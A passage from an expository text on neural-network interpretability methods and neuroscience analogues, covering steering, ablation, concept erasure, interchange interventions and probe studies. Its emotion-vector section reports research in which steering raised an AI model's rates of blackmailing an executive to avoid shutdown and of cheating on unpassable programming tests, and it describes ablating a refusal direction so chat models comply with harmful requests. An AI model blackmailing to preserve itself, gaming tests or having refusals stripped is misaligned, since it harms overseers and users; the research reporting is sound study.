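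In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens finds almost nothing. The early layers may contain no concepts in a form that the model could put into words, or the averaged slopes may be too crude to relate such early layers to the output. The researchers can't yet tell which. When they blended the input vectors for two countries, activations began to settle sharply on one country or the other at about the depth where the lens starts to work. One version of this measurement didn't use the lens, so the result makes it more likely that something in the model itself changes there.

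Results can also depend on how researchers apply the lens. Wang and Reid found two results that held when they listed the top eight words but disappeared when they broke the activation down into a few J-lens vectors. In one case, they also found a clear effect from removing ten directions but none from removing one. One of their models, Huginn, which runs the same four layers repeatedly, passed one test of writing to the J-space and failed another. Swaps changed how it reported content it had computed itself in 98% of cases, but in all 97 attempts it failed to report concepts that the researchers had added from outside.

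Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, and thinks it is mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses about why a model behaved oddly. Gurnee and colleagues are similarly cautious about using it to watch for harmful plans. A plan may have no one-word name, and a harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space, as the line breaks did.

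## Intervening on the internal activity of artificial networks

Researchers who intervene on an artificial network mostly use one of three edits. If $h$ is the activation at one layer and position, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, they are

$$\text{ablation:}\quad h' = h - (v^{T}h)\,v$$

$$\text{steering:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$\text{patching:}\quad h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

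Ablation removes the activation's component along $v$. Steering adds a fixed amount $\alpha$ of $v$, regardless of how much the activation already contains. Patching uses two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base's activation with the corresponding part of the source's. The matrix $P$ projects onto the subspace the researcher is testing. For a single direction, $P = vv^{T}$.

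Suppose that the base activation is (2, 1), the source activation is (−1, 3), $v$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 3:

| Edit | Result | Closest experiment in a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (0, 1) | Silencing neurons with a drug or light |
| Steering | (5, 1) | Stimulating neurons with current or light |
| Patching | (−1, 1) | Using light to activate the neurons that a stimulus normally activates |

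Each edit leaves the second number at 1 and sets the value along $v$ to zero, the old value plus 3, or the value from another input.

Here $v$ picks out a single unit, but researchers more often edit directions that involve many units. Ablating $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ from the same activation gives (0.8, −0.6), which changes both units. To do this in a brain, an experimenter would have to raise the activity of some neurons and lower that of others, by amounts that depended on their activity at that moment. Patching is even harder to imitate, because light can add a pattern of activity to a brain but can't first remove the existing one.

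Ablation, which sets the amount of $v$ to zero, can give the later layers a value they never normally receive. This happens, for example, if the amount in ordinary text ranges from 4 to 6. Researchers therefore often set the amount to its average instead.

Ablation tests whether a behavior depends on a pattern of activity, and steering tests whether adding the pattern is enough to produce the behavior, so the two are most informative together. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in each of several chat models that controlled whether the model refused a request. Ablating it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. By the standards used for brain stimulation, the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

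### Removing information from an activation

Ablating one direction often leaves information about a concept in other directions. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection to remove this remaining information. They train a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the concept from the activations. They then remove the direction of $w$ by multiplying each activation by $I - ww^{T}/\lVert w\rVert^2$. They train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat the process until a new classifier does no better than chance.

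This can remove much more than the concept. Suppose two units, like the pair of neurons described earlier, have a noise correlation of 0.5 and a signal only in the first. Then $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$, and the best classifier's weights are proportional to (2, −1). Deleting that direction reduces $d'^2$ from 1.33 to 0.14. Removing the remaining signal takes a second round, which deletes the only direction left and therefore the whole activation.

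Nora Belrose and colleagues worked out the smallest edit that is enough in 2023. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Their method is called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. For a concept with two values, it computes

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{T}(h-\mu)}{w^{T}\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

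where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. The weights $w$ point in the same direction as those of the best linear decoder. LEACE uses them to measure the concept, but subtracts along $\Delta\mu$, the direction in which the means differ. In the example, it leaves the second unit alone and replaces the first unit's deviation from its mean with half of the second unit's deviation. This equalises the two means and keeps the noise that the units share.

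Neither method guarantees that a nonlinear decoder can't recover the concept. If a unit is always 0 for one value of the concept and equally often 1 or −1 for the other, its mean is 0 in both cases. LEACE then changes nothing, although squaring the unit's value reveals the concept perfectly.

In amnesic probing, researchers remove a concept this way and then measure how much worse the model does at its own task. Some newer methods edit the weights instead, so the change applies to every input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses one of these, PISCES, as a way to erase concepts from a model.

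### How much of an effect passes through a component

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one part of the network. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 in 2020. They changed the word "nurse" to "man" in prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured how this affected the model's preference for "she" over "he" as the next word. Let $Y(x, m)$ be that preference when the input is $x$ and one component, such as a unit, has the value $m$. If changing the input from $x$ to $x'$ would change the component from $m$ to $m'$, then

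$$\text{total effect} = Y(x', m') - Y(x, m)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(x, m') - Y(x, m), \qquad \text{direct effect} = Y(x', m) - Y(x, m)$$

To find the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the original input and patches in only the component's new value. Vig's team found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect.

The shares of the effect attributed to individual components need not add up to 100%. Suppose that two components each have the value 1 on the original input and 0 on the changed one. If the output is their product, patching either component reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each appears to carry the whole effect. If the output is the larger of the two values, patching either component changes nothing, so neither appears to carry any of the effect. A component with an indirect effect of zero may therefore still contribute to the output if another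 component can compensate when it is patched, much as the midbrain supported vision in monkeys with damage to the visual cortex.

### Why a predicted change is stronger evidence than damage

Ablation can disrupt a computation for many reasons. Suppose a network names capital cities, and a researcher thinks a certain direction encodes the country. If she is right, ablating it might make 90% of the answers wrong. If the direction only helps the network answer questions in general, ablating it might make 60% of them wrong. A wrong answer would then favour her hypothesis over this alternative by only 1.5 to 1.

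Suppose she patches the direction from a prompt about Italy into a prompt about France. If her hypothesis is right, the answer might become "Rome" 80% of the time. If the patch only disrupts the computation, the answer could be almost anything, and "Rome" might appear 1% of the time. Getting "Rome" would then favour her hypothesis over mere disruption by 80 to 1. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning explains why the predicted shift in the choices of Salzman's monkeys was better evidence about the motion area MT than a general rise in errors would have been.

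The network would also output "Rome" if the direction encoded the capital instead of the country. The researcher can tell which one it encodes by making the same swap in questions about the country's language or currency, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped France for China.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests an explicit prediction of how a patch will change the network's output. The researcher first writes a causal model, a small algorithm with named intermediate variables that she thinks the network might use, and matches each variable to a part of the network. She then runs the algorithm on the base input, but with one variable set to the value it has on the source input. The result is the predicted output. She makes the matching patch in the network and checks whether its output agrees. The proportion of swaps on which the two outputs agree is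 the interchange intervention accuracy. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), if this accuracy is 100% for every variable, all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and must output "true" only if both are true. It has two hidden units,

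$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. It gets all four cases right. The proposed causal model has two intermediate variables, one for each input.

The most obvious alignment, in which $h_1$ holds the first input and $h_2$ the second, fails when tested by intervention. The hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source (1, 1). Replacing the first variable in the causal model with its source value makes both inputs true, so the output should become "true". But replacing $h_1$ in the network with its source value gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the output stays "false".

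The guess is wrong, although it fails on only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source for this variable. Its accuracy is 94%, but a network that always output "false" would score 75%.

The causal model is right, because the network keeps the two inputs separate, but along directions at an angle to its units. Rotating the hidden activation back by 20° recovers $(x_1, x_2)$ exactly. Swapping the first rotated coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the output becomes "true" as predicted. With this rotation, all 16 swaps give the predicted output.

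### Learning which subspace to swap

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns it. They patch with

$$P = R^{T} D R$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after each swap match the causal model's predictions as closely as possible. The network's own weights don't change.

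The researchers tested the method on a small network that had learned to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The natural algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, the learned subspaces for these two results reached 100% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The best groups of individual units found by searching reached only 60%.

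They also tried to split the subspace for "the first pair matches" into smaller parts that stored the objects. This worked no better than chance, so the network seemed to store the computed relation instead of the objects.

A second experiment gave the same perfect score but led to a different conclusion. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by a single word. Swapping a learned subspace changed the answers exactly as if the subspace held the relation between the two words, such as whether one was a more general term for the other. But this subspace could be split almost perfectly into two parts, each storing the identity of one word, so the network may not have worked out the relation until a later layer. Testing only the first causal model would have been misleading about what the network had computed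 by that point.

A learned subspace can also fit too well, for the same reason as a complex probe. The reported accuracies are the best of three runs, measured on the same examples used to learn the rotations. The researchers also applied the method to untrained networks that performed the comparison task at chance. It found nothing in small networks, but when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, it found subspaces whose swaps followed the causal model more often than chance. They conclude that the method can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The result also shows that a large network gives the search more chances to find a subspace that the network doesn't normally use.

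The original search method required researchers to choose the size of each subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the size, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form that replaces the rotation with any learnable transformation that can be undone. With more flexible transformations, researchers can find variables that a rotation would miss, but they can also more easily fit a causal model that the network doesn't implement. The paper also examines swaps that produce activations unlike the network's normal ones.

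### How Anthropic extracted emotion vectors

Interchange interventions need a causal model, which nobody has for most of what a chatbot does. Steering needs only a direction, so researchers can use it to study behaviour that is much less well defined. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used steering to study how concepts such as desperation and calm influence Claude Sonnet 4.5.

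The team at Anthropic listed 171 emotion words. For each one, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. Every story featured a character who felt the emotion, but the instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The researchers ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear. They then calculated

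$$v_e = (I - UU^{T})(\bar{h}_e - \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation for stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all emotions. The columns of $U$ are the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, enough of them to account for half of that variation. Removing these directions reduced fluctuations unrelated to emotion, though the main results were similar without this step.

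### What the emotion vectors tracked

The vectors responded to emotional content even when the text didn't name the emotion. For instance, the "happy" vector became more active when a user mentioned a daughter's first steps. In another test, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The two prompts differed only in the dose, which was either 1,000 milligrams or a dangerous 8,000. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, so it was responding to the danger and not to the user's stated mood.

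The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. Their values at the end of a user's message were almost unrelated to their values just before the model's reply (a correlation of 0.11). The values just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than the values at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that the model might maintain for a character even when the character's words didn't show it. They trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions in artificial dialogues. On held-out dialogues, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the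 artificial dialogues. The held-out dialogues wouldn't have revealed this, because they were produced by the same process as the training dialogues.

### Steering preferences

To measure the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher if they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower if they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

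The model might have represented pleasant activities as pleasant without using that information to choose. To test this, the team steered the model on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half as a control. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise the chance of choosing an activity from 50% to about 77%. Across 35 emotion vectors, the correlation between a vector's activity and preference in the original test predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85).

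This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance would have been, because the researchers could predict which vectors would raise the scores and which would lower them. But the added vectors were large, each half as long as a typical activation, and at that strength the model sometimes stopped responding to the activity it was asked about. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people while steered towards "blissful", it wrote cheerfully about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore have come from replacing the activity's meaning instead of changing the model's attitude to it.

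The researchers could predict preferences about equally well from the vectors in any layer they examined, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Later parts of the network therefore seem to use information about preferences mainly from the middle layers. The researchers could not have learned this from correlations alone.

### Steering towards blackmail and cheating

The researchers next used much weaker steering in two situations where the model sometimes misbehaves. The first was the scenario in which an AI assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. The second was a set of programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without doing the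 task. The table gives the results for one version of the blackmail scenario and one programming task, with vectors 5% as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Cheating showed a similar pattern across all seven programming tasks. The rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering towards it.

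Adding and subtracting a vector had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the direction matters. Both change the activation by the same amount, so general disruption should have had similar effects in both cases. But the results for "calm" and "desperate" are not fully independent. When the team projected the "calm" vector onto the model's output vocabulary, "desperate" was among the words it suppressed most, so steering towards one probably means steering away from the other to some extent.

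The effects of other vectors were harder to predict. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is positive or negative can't explain the results. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, as did weak steering towards "angry". Stronger "angry" steering lowered the rate because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage over the executive. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. The blackmail rate therefore understates how badly the model behaved in these runs.

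The team also checked whether the vectors simply carried the content of the stories. At the start of a conversation, they steered the model and asked it what had just happened. The model correctly replied that it had no context, though sometimes in a different tone, and didn't invent events from the stories.

These experiments show that desperation in this sense can cause the misbehaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it did so in the unsteered runs. Blackmail was more common in versions of the scenario that activated "desperate" more, though there were only six versions. Steering away from "desperate" doesn't settle the question either. If an activation contains 2 units of a direction and the researcher subtracts 5, the result is −3, which may make the model unusually composed instead of merely removing its desperation. Ablation would set the component to zero, so it tests more directly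 whether the original activity was necessary.

Steering could change the model's behaviour without visibly changing its writing. On the programming task in the table, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat while its reasoning remained calm and methodical. In a separate test, steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" had the drawback of making the model more likely to agree with users' implausible claims, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher.

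Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for these influences on behaviour, and stress that their results don't show that the model feels anything.

### A reproduction on a smaller model

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the extraction and preference experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. He used the same numbers of emotion words, topics and stories as the original.

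The decoding results replicated well. Of 12 situations that implied an emotion, nine activated the intended vector more than any of the other 11. For 139 of the 171 emotions, the vector's activity correlated with the model's preferences at above 0.3 or below −0.3. The correlation for "hostile" was −0.71, close to the −0.74 in Claude.

Steering Llama with vectors associated with liked activities made it prefer the steered activities less, and only three of the 35 vectors changed preferences in the expected direction. The correlation between a vector's original relation to preference and its steering effect was −0.96, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Hong's criterion for a causal effect ignored the sign, so this result counted as a success.

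The effects were also tiny. Steering towards "content" lowered the scores by 4.6 points on average, which would reduce the model's chance of making a given choice from 50% to about 49%. A correlation near −1 means that the effects were consistently ordered, which is possible even when they are small.

Hong thinks the sign reversed because positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe and unpleasant activities more strongly, which outweighed the gains for helpful ones. In an earlier, smaller run without the unsafe activities, steering towards "grateful" raised the average score, but only by 0.5 points. He attributes the small effects to Llama's weaker preferences, since its scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. But a 3.6-fold difference can't account for effects nearly 50 times smaller, and the true difference in range is probably less, because he compared category averages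 in Llama with scores for single activities in Claude.

The choice of layers may matter more. Anthropic's team steered several middle layers at once and found that steering other layers had little effect. Hong steered only layer 21 of 32, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The original study had used that depth for most of its analyses, but not for steering preferences. Hong may therefore have changed the activations after Llama had already used them to compare the activities.

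*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a different problem in Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, where steering with emotion vectors activated Chinese-language tokens. Adding a direction to the activations can evidently have effects unrelated to an emotion even when the direction detects that emotion reliably. Steering several of Llama's middle layers and reporting the change for each type of activity would help show whether the reversal comes from the model or from where Hong intervened.

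## Does decodable information get used?

Hong's emotion vectors predicted Llama's preferences well, but steering with them hardly changed those preferences. Results like this matter because researchers can decode far more information than they can test by intervention. If brains and networks used most of the information that can be decoded from them, decoding alone would be a reasonable guide to what they do. The best-known test of this in brains had a surprising result, and neuroscientists still disagree about what it means.

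### A decision signal that monkeys seemed not to need

Some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. In one task, a monkey judges the direction of moving dots and answers by looking at one of two targets. If one target lies in a neuron's preferred place, the neuron's firing ramps up or down while the dots move, faster when the motion is stronger. This looks like a running total of the evidence, so many researchers thought that LIP added up the motion signals from MT to reach a decision.

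Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas in monkeys doing this task. The average choice probability (how well a neuron's activity predicts the choice when the stimulus is fixed) was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. If the noise is normally distributed, the formula given earlier converts these values to correlations of 0.44 and 0.09 with the quantity that determines the choice. LIP neurons would then share about 19% of their variance with that quantity, and MT neurons less than 1%.

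The researchers next silenced each area by injecting muscimol where they had found the most typical neurons. They estimated that each injection silenced tissue within about 2.5 mm. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5%. It returned to normal when the dots moved to a part of the visual field that the silenced tissue did not cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys less alert. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys showed no bias towards either target.

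The LIP injections did affect behaviour in another task. When monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for the same reward, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection less often, and their eye movements to it were less accurate. Katz and colleagues also checked whether the monkeys had changed how they used the motion evidence. The motion came in seven pulses, and each pulse influenced the choice about as much with LIP silenced as without. In six further sessions, they placed both targets on the affected side to make it harder for LIP in the other hemisphere to take over, but performance still did not clearly change.

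### Where the dots were, and how soon the monkeys adapted

Katz and colleagues had placed a target, never the dots, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons respond to, and suggested that placing the dots there might reveal more. Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, tried both arrangements and found that inactivation impaired decisions more when the stimulus was in the affected region than when a target was. This is good evidence that the area helps to evaluate what the monkey sees, but weaker support for the running-total theory, because the ramping activity appears in neurons whose preferred location contains a target.

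Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, kept a target in the affected region but silenced about one and a half times as much tissue. They first mapped the neurons that stayed active while a monkey planned an eye movement, which in some animals spanned up to 10 mm of cortex, and aimed to silence most of them. They used muscimol in three monkeys, and in a fourth they made the neurons sensitive to a drug that suppressed them. Two monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two flashed targets had appeared first.

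In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side and 80 to 100% when it was on the other. The bias faded and was almost gone by trial 500. It was also weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys that received muscimol. Yet the neurons stayed silent throughout each session, and two monkeys tested at the end still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side. The monkeys had therefore learned to do the task without the silenced tissue.

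An average over a whole session can hide such an effect. If a bias shrank steadily to zero over the first 500 trials of a 2,000-trial session, its average would be an eighth of its starting size. However, Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working for the remaining neurons to compensate almost immediately. They also suggest that the conspicuous motion pulses in the earlier task may have discouraged monkeys from adding up evidence over time.

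Results from MT make rapid compensation more plausible. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that silencing small groups of similarly tuned neurons with light changed monkeys' choices and confidence. The effects weakened over each session and were largely absent when the stimulus and silencing lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. Katz's monkeys watched motion for about a second, yet silencing a much larger part of MT impaired them severely. An area that the animal uses can therefore seem unnecessary if an experimenter silences too little of it.

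These replies make it hard to maintain that LIP plays no part in such decisions, but its role remains unclear. Jeurissen and colleagues argue that silencing LIP in one hemisphere should produce a bias, because LIP in the other hemisphere still carries evidence for both answers. But a monkey that found targets on one side less attractive would show the same bias, and inactivation had no consistent effect on how well the monkeys used the evidence. Choice probability also remains a poor guide to an area's importance, because in Katz's experiment, silencing the area with the much weaker choice signal impaired performance far more.

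### Choice signals in silenced tissue

Even within one patch of cortex, signals that predict choices equally well can have different origins. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) studied local field potentials, the voltage fluctuations that many cells near an electrode produce together. Part of this signal comes from input from elsewhere, and that part persists when muscimol stops local neurons from spiking. The team recorded from MT in two monkeys judging motion and from V4, another visual area, in two judging shapes. Muscimol in either area made the monkeys worse at their task.

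The researchers calculated choice probability from the strength of the fluctuations in different frequency bands:

| Frequency band | Choice probability before muscimol | Choice probability after muscimol |
|---|---|---|
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |

Before the injection, the two bands predicted choices about equally well. Afterwards, only low gamma still predicted them. The local neurons were no longer sending spikes, so low gamma could not have influenced the choices through them. At lower frequencies, between 5 and 30 Hz, much of the relation to choice reflected the outcomes of earlier trials.

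Hou and colleagues interpret the loss of the high-gamma signal as consistent with a causal contribution to the decision. This inference is weaker than the inference that a choice signal can't depend on local spikes if it survives silencing. High-gamma activity closely follows local spiking, so silencing the neurons could abolish its relation to choice even if that relation came from feedback and the signal never influenced the choice.

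The team also trained decoders to identify the stimulus from high-gamma activity. In V4, accuracy was 62.6% before muscimol and 61.6% after. The decoders could therefore still identify the shape from tissue that was no longer sending spikes to the rest of the brain, although some of the signal may have come from working tissue nearby. In MT, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 51.9%, which is close to chance, but the drop was not statistically significant.

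### Which decodable categories predict reaction times

Researchers can rarely silence part of a healthy person's brain this precisely, so studies of people usually look for a closer match between decoding and behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used the test Ritchie and colleagues had favoured, which checks whether people are slower to categorise objects whose brain responses lie close to the decoder's boundary.

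The researchers analysed two sets of fMRI data, each from 15 people who looked at pictures while doing an unrelated task. Separate groups of 50 people categorised the same pictures online, which provided reaction times. At each voxel, they trained a decoder on activity in the surrounding patch of brain. They tested whether the decoder could tell the categories apart, and then whether each picture's distance from the decoder's boundary predicted its reaction time, for the pictures on each side.

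| Distinction | Voxels where decoding worked | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second set | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for other objects |

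Decoding succeeded in many more places than the stricter test did. Animacy could be decoded throughout the ventral visual stream, the pathway involved in recognising objects, but the relation between distance from the boundary and reaction time was strongest towards the front. Some of the null results may reflect the small number of people scanned. A complete account of how people categorise objects would still have to explain why distance predicted reaction times for animate objects but not for inanimate ones. Perhaps people look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none, in which case they may not use a boundary the way the test assumes.

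Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, point out that earlier studies of this kind had not controlled for visual properties such as shape. Typically shaped animals might be easier to decode and quicker to categorise even if the brain region had no role in the judgement. Grootswagers and colleagues themselves say that a correlation with reaction time shows only that the information is in a suitable format, not that it causes the behaviour. A later paper on pictures of scenes, *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, likewise describes the step from correlation to behavioural relevance as an assumption.

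### Early evidence from language models

Researchers can train artificial networks on tasks for which they know some information is useless. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence implied another, using only examples with the same value of a grammatical property, such as tense. The property could not help the networks choose an answer, but probes still recovered it from the trained networks. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. In simpler artificial tasks, probes could recover a property well above chance even when it varied at random, independently of the correct answer.

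Yanai Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing in the same year to find out which grammatical properties BERT relied on to predict missing words. They removed each property from BERT's activations by iterative nullspace projection, and removed the same number of random directions for comparison. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property would damage BERT's predictions. For instance, removing information about parts of speech did a lot of damage, but removing information about where phrases began and ended did very little.

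These experiments established that a network can contain information that it doesn't use for the task being tested. Amnesic probing is less reliable for ranking properties by importance, because removing random directions as a control accounts for the number of dimensions removed, but not for what else the dimensions removed for each property contain.

### What a truth probe detects and what the model uses

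Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that Lennart Bürger and colleagues had developed in 2024 to tell whether a language model is processing a true or a false statement. Tiwari and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, after instructing the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Earlier work had shown that interventions on the truth direction could change a model's answers, and the team wanted to know which parts of the direction were responsible.

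They used a sparse autoencoder to write each activation as a sum of features. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $w$ holds the probe's weights, then removing the feature changes the probe's output $p$ and the model's preference $M$ for "True" over "False" by about

$$\Delta p = -f_i\,(w^{T}d_i), \qquad \Delta M \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}$$

A feature with strength 2, alignment $w^{T}d_i$ of 1 and slope $\partial M/\partial f_i$ of 0 affects the probe but not the answer. Ranking by alignment alone would put a feature with an alignment of 3 above it, but if that feature's strength is always 0, removing it changes nothing.

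The team ranked the features in two ways, by the size of their alignment with the probe and by the average size of their slope. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both lists. The team then removed features that ranked highly on both lists (shared), features that ranked highly only for the probe (probe-only), or the same number of random features, and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

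| Test | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, largest effect | 27% | 6% | 1% |
| Average over five repeats | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Features chosen on half the statements, tested on the other half | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output nearly five times as much as removing the shared ones, but flipped fewer answers. This is good evidence that some of what the probe detects has little influence on the answer. The headline figures of 27% and 6% exaggerate the difference, however. In the held-out test, removing shared features flipped less than 1.5 times as many answers as removing probe-only ones. The comparison also favours the shared features, since the team chose them partly because the model's output was sensitive to them.

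Another result in the paper is more encouraging for probes. The team ranked features by how much they contributed to the probe's output, taking into account how strongly each was active. Removing the top 16 flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with only 6.1% for the 16 features best aligned with the probe. The ranking used no information about what affected the model's answers, yet it found features that did. The study is therefore stronger evidence against interpreting a probe's weights by themselves than against using probes to find information the model uses.

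A feature's alignment with the probe was a poor guide to whether the model used it, but much better than guessing. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, about 20 times the 0.6 expected by chance. Even the probe-only features flipped about six times as many answers as random ones.

In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 of the model's answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The answers flipped whether or not the new ones were correct, so the flips did not make the model more honest.

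### Whether information becomes usable later in training

A network may develop a representation before it learns to use it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a set of open language models whose developers released versions saved during training. The tests covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training. At each point, Xun trained a probe to predict the correct answer from the model's activations, then added the probe's direction to the activations to see whether the model became more likely to give that answer.

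The probes were almost perfect from the first point tested, after 1,000 training steps, when the larger models' own answers were still close to chance. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, steering had no detectable effect compared with random directions of the same length. In four others, all early in training, it pushed the model away from the correct answer. It helped in only one, and that effect had disappeared by the next point tested. In most of these models, control never appeared, although the title suggests that it arrives after a delay.

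This could have happened for several reasons other than the model ignoring the information. The tasks were simple contrasts between answers, so the probes may have relied on obvious clues in the prompt. Steering with a probe's weights may also have been a poor test, since some of those weights may only cancel noise. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements changed a model's outputs more effectively than using directions from other kinds of probe.

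Xun argues that as models grow, they use the information a probe detects less. He bases this on the effect of a fixed push divided by the typical amount of the probe's direction in the activation, a ratio that stayed below about 0.1%. But this ratio also falls if the typical amount grows while the effect of the push stays the same. His data therefore show that the pushes had little effect, but not that models use the information less as they grow.

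Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found nearly the opposite order in two of the same models. They studied 12 properties of text, such as parts of speech and how common a word is. At 19 points in training, they measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along the directions a probe used for each property, and subtracted the sensitivity for probes trained on random labels. The first clear peak in sensitivity came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

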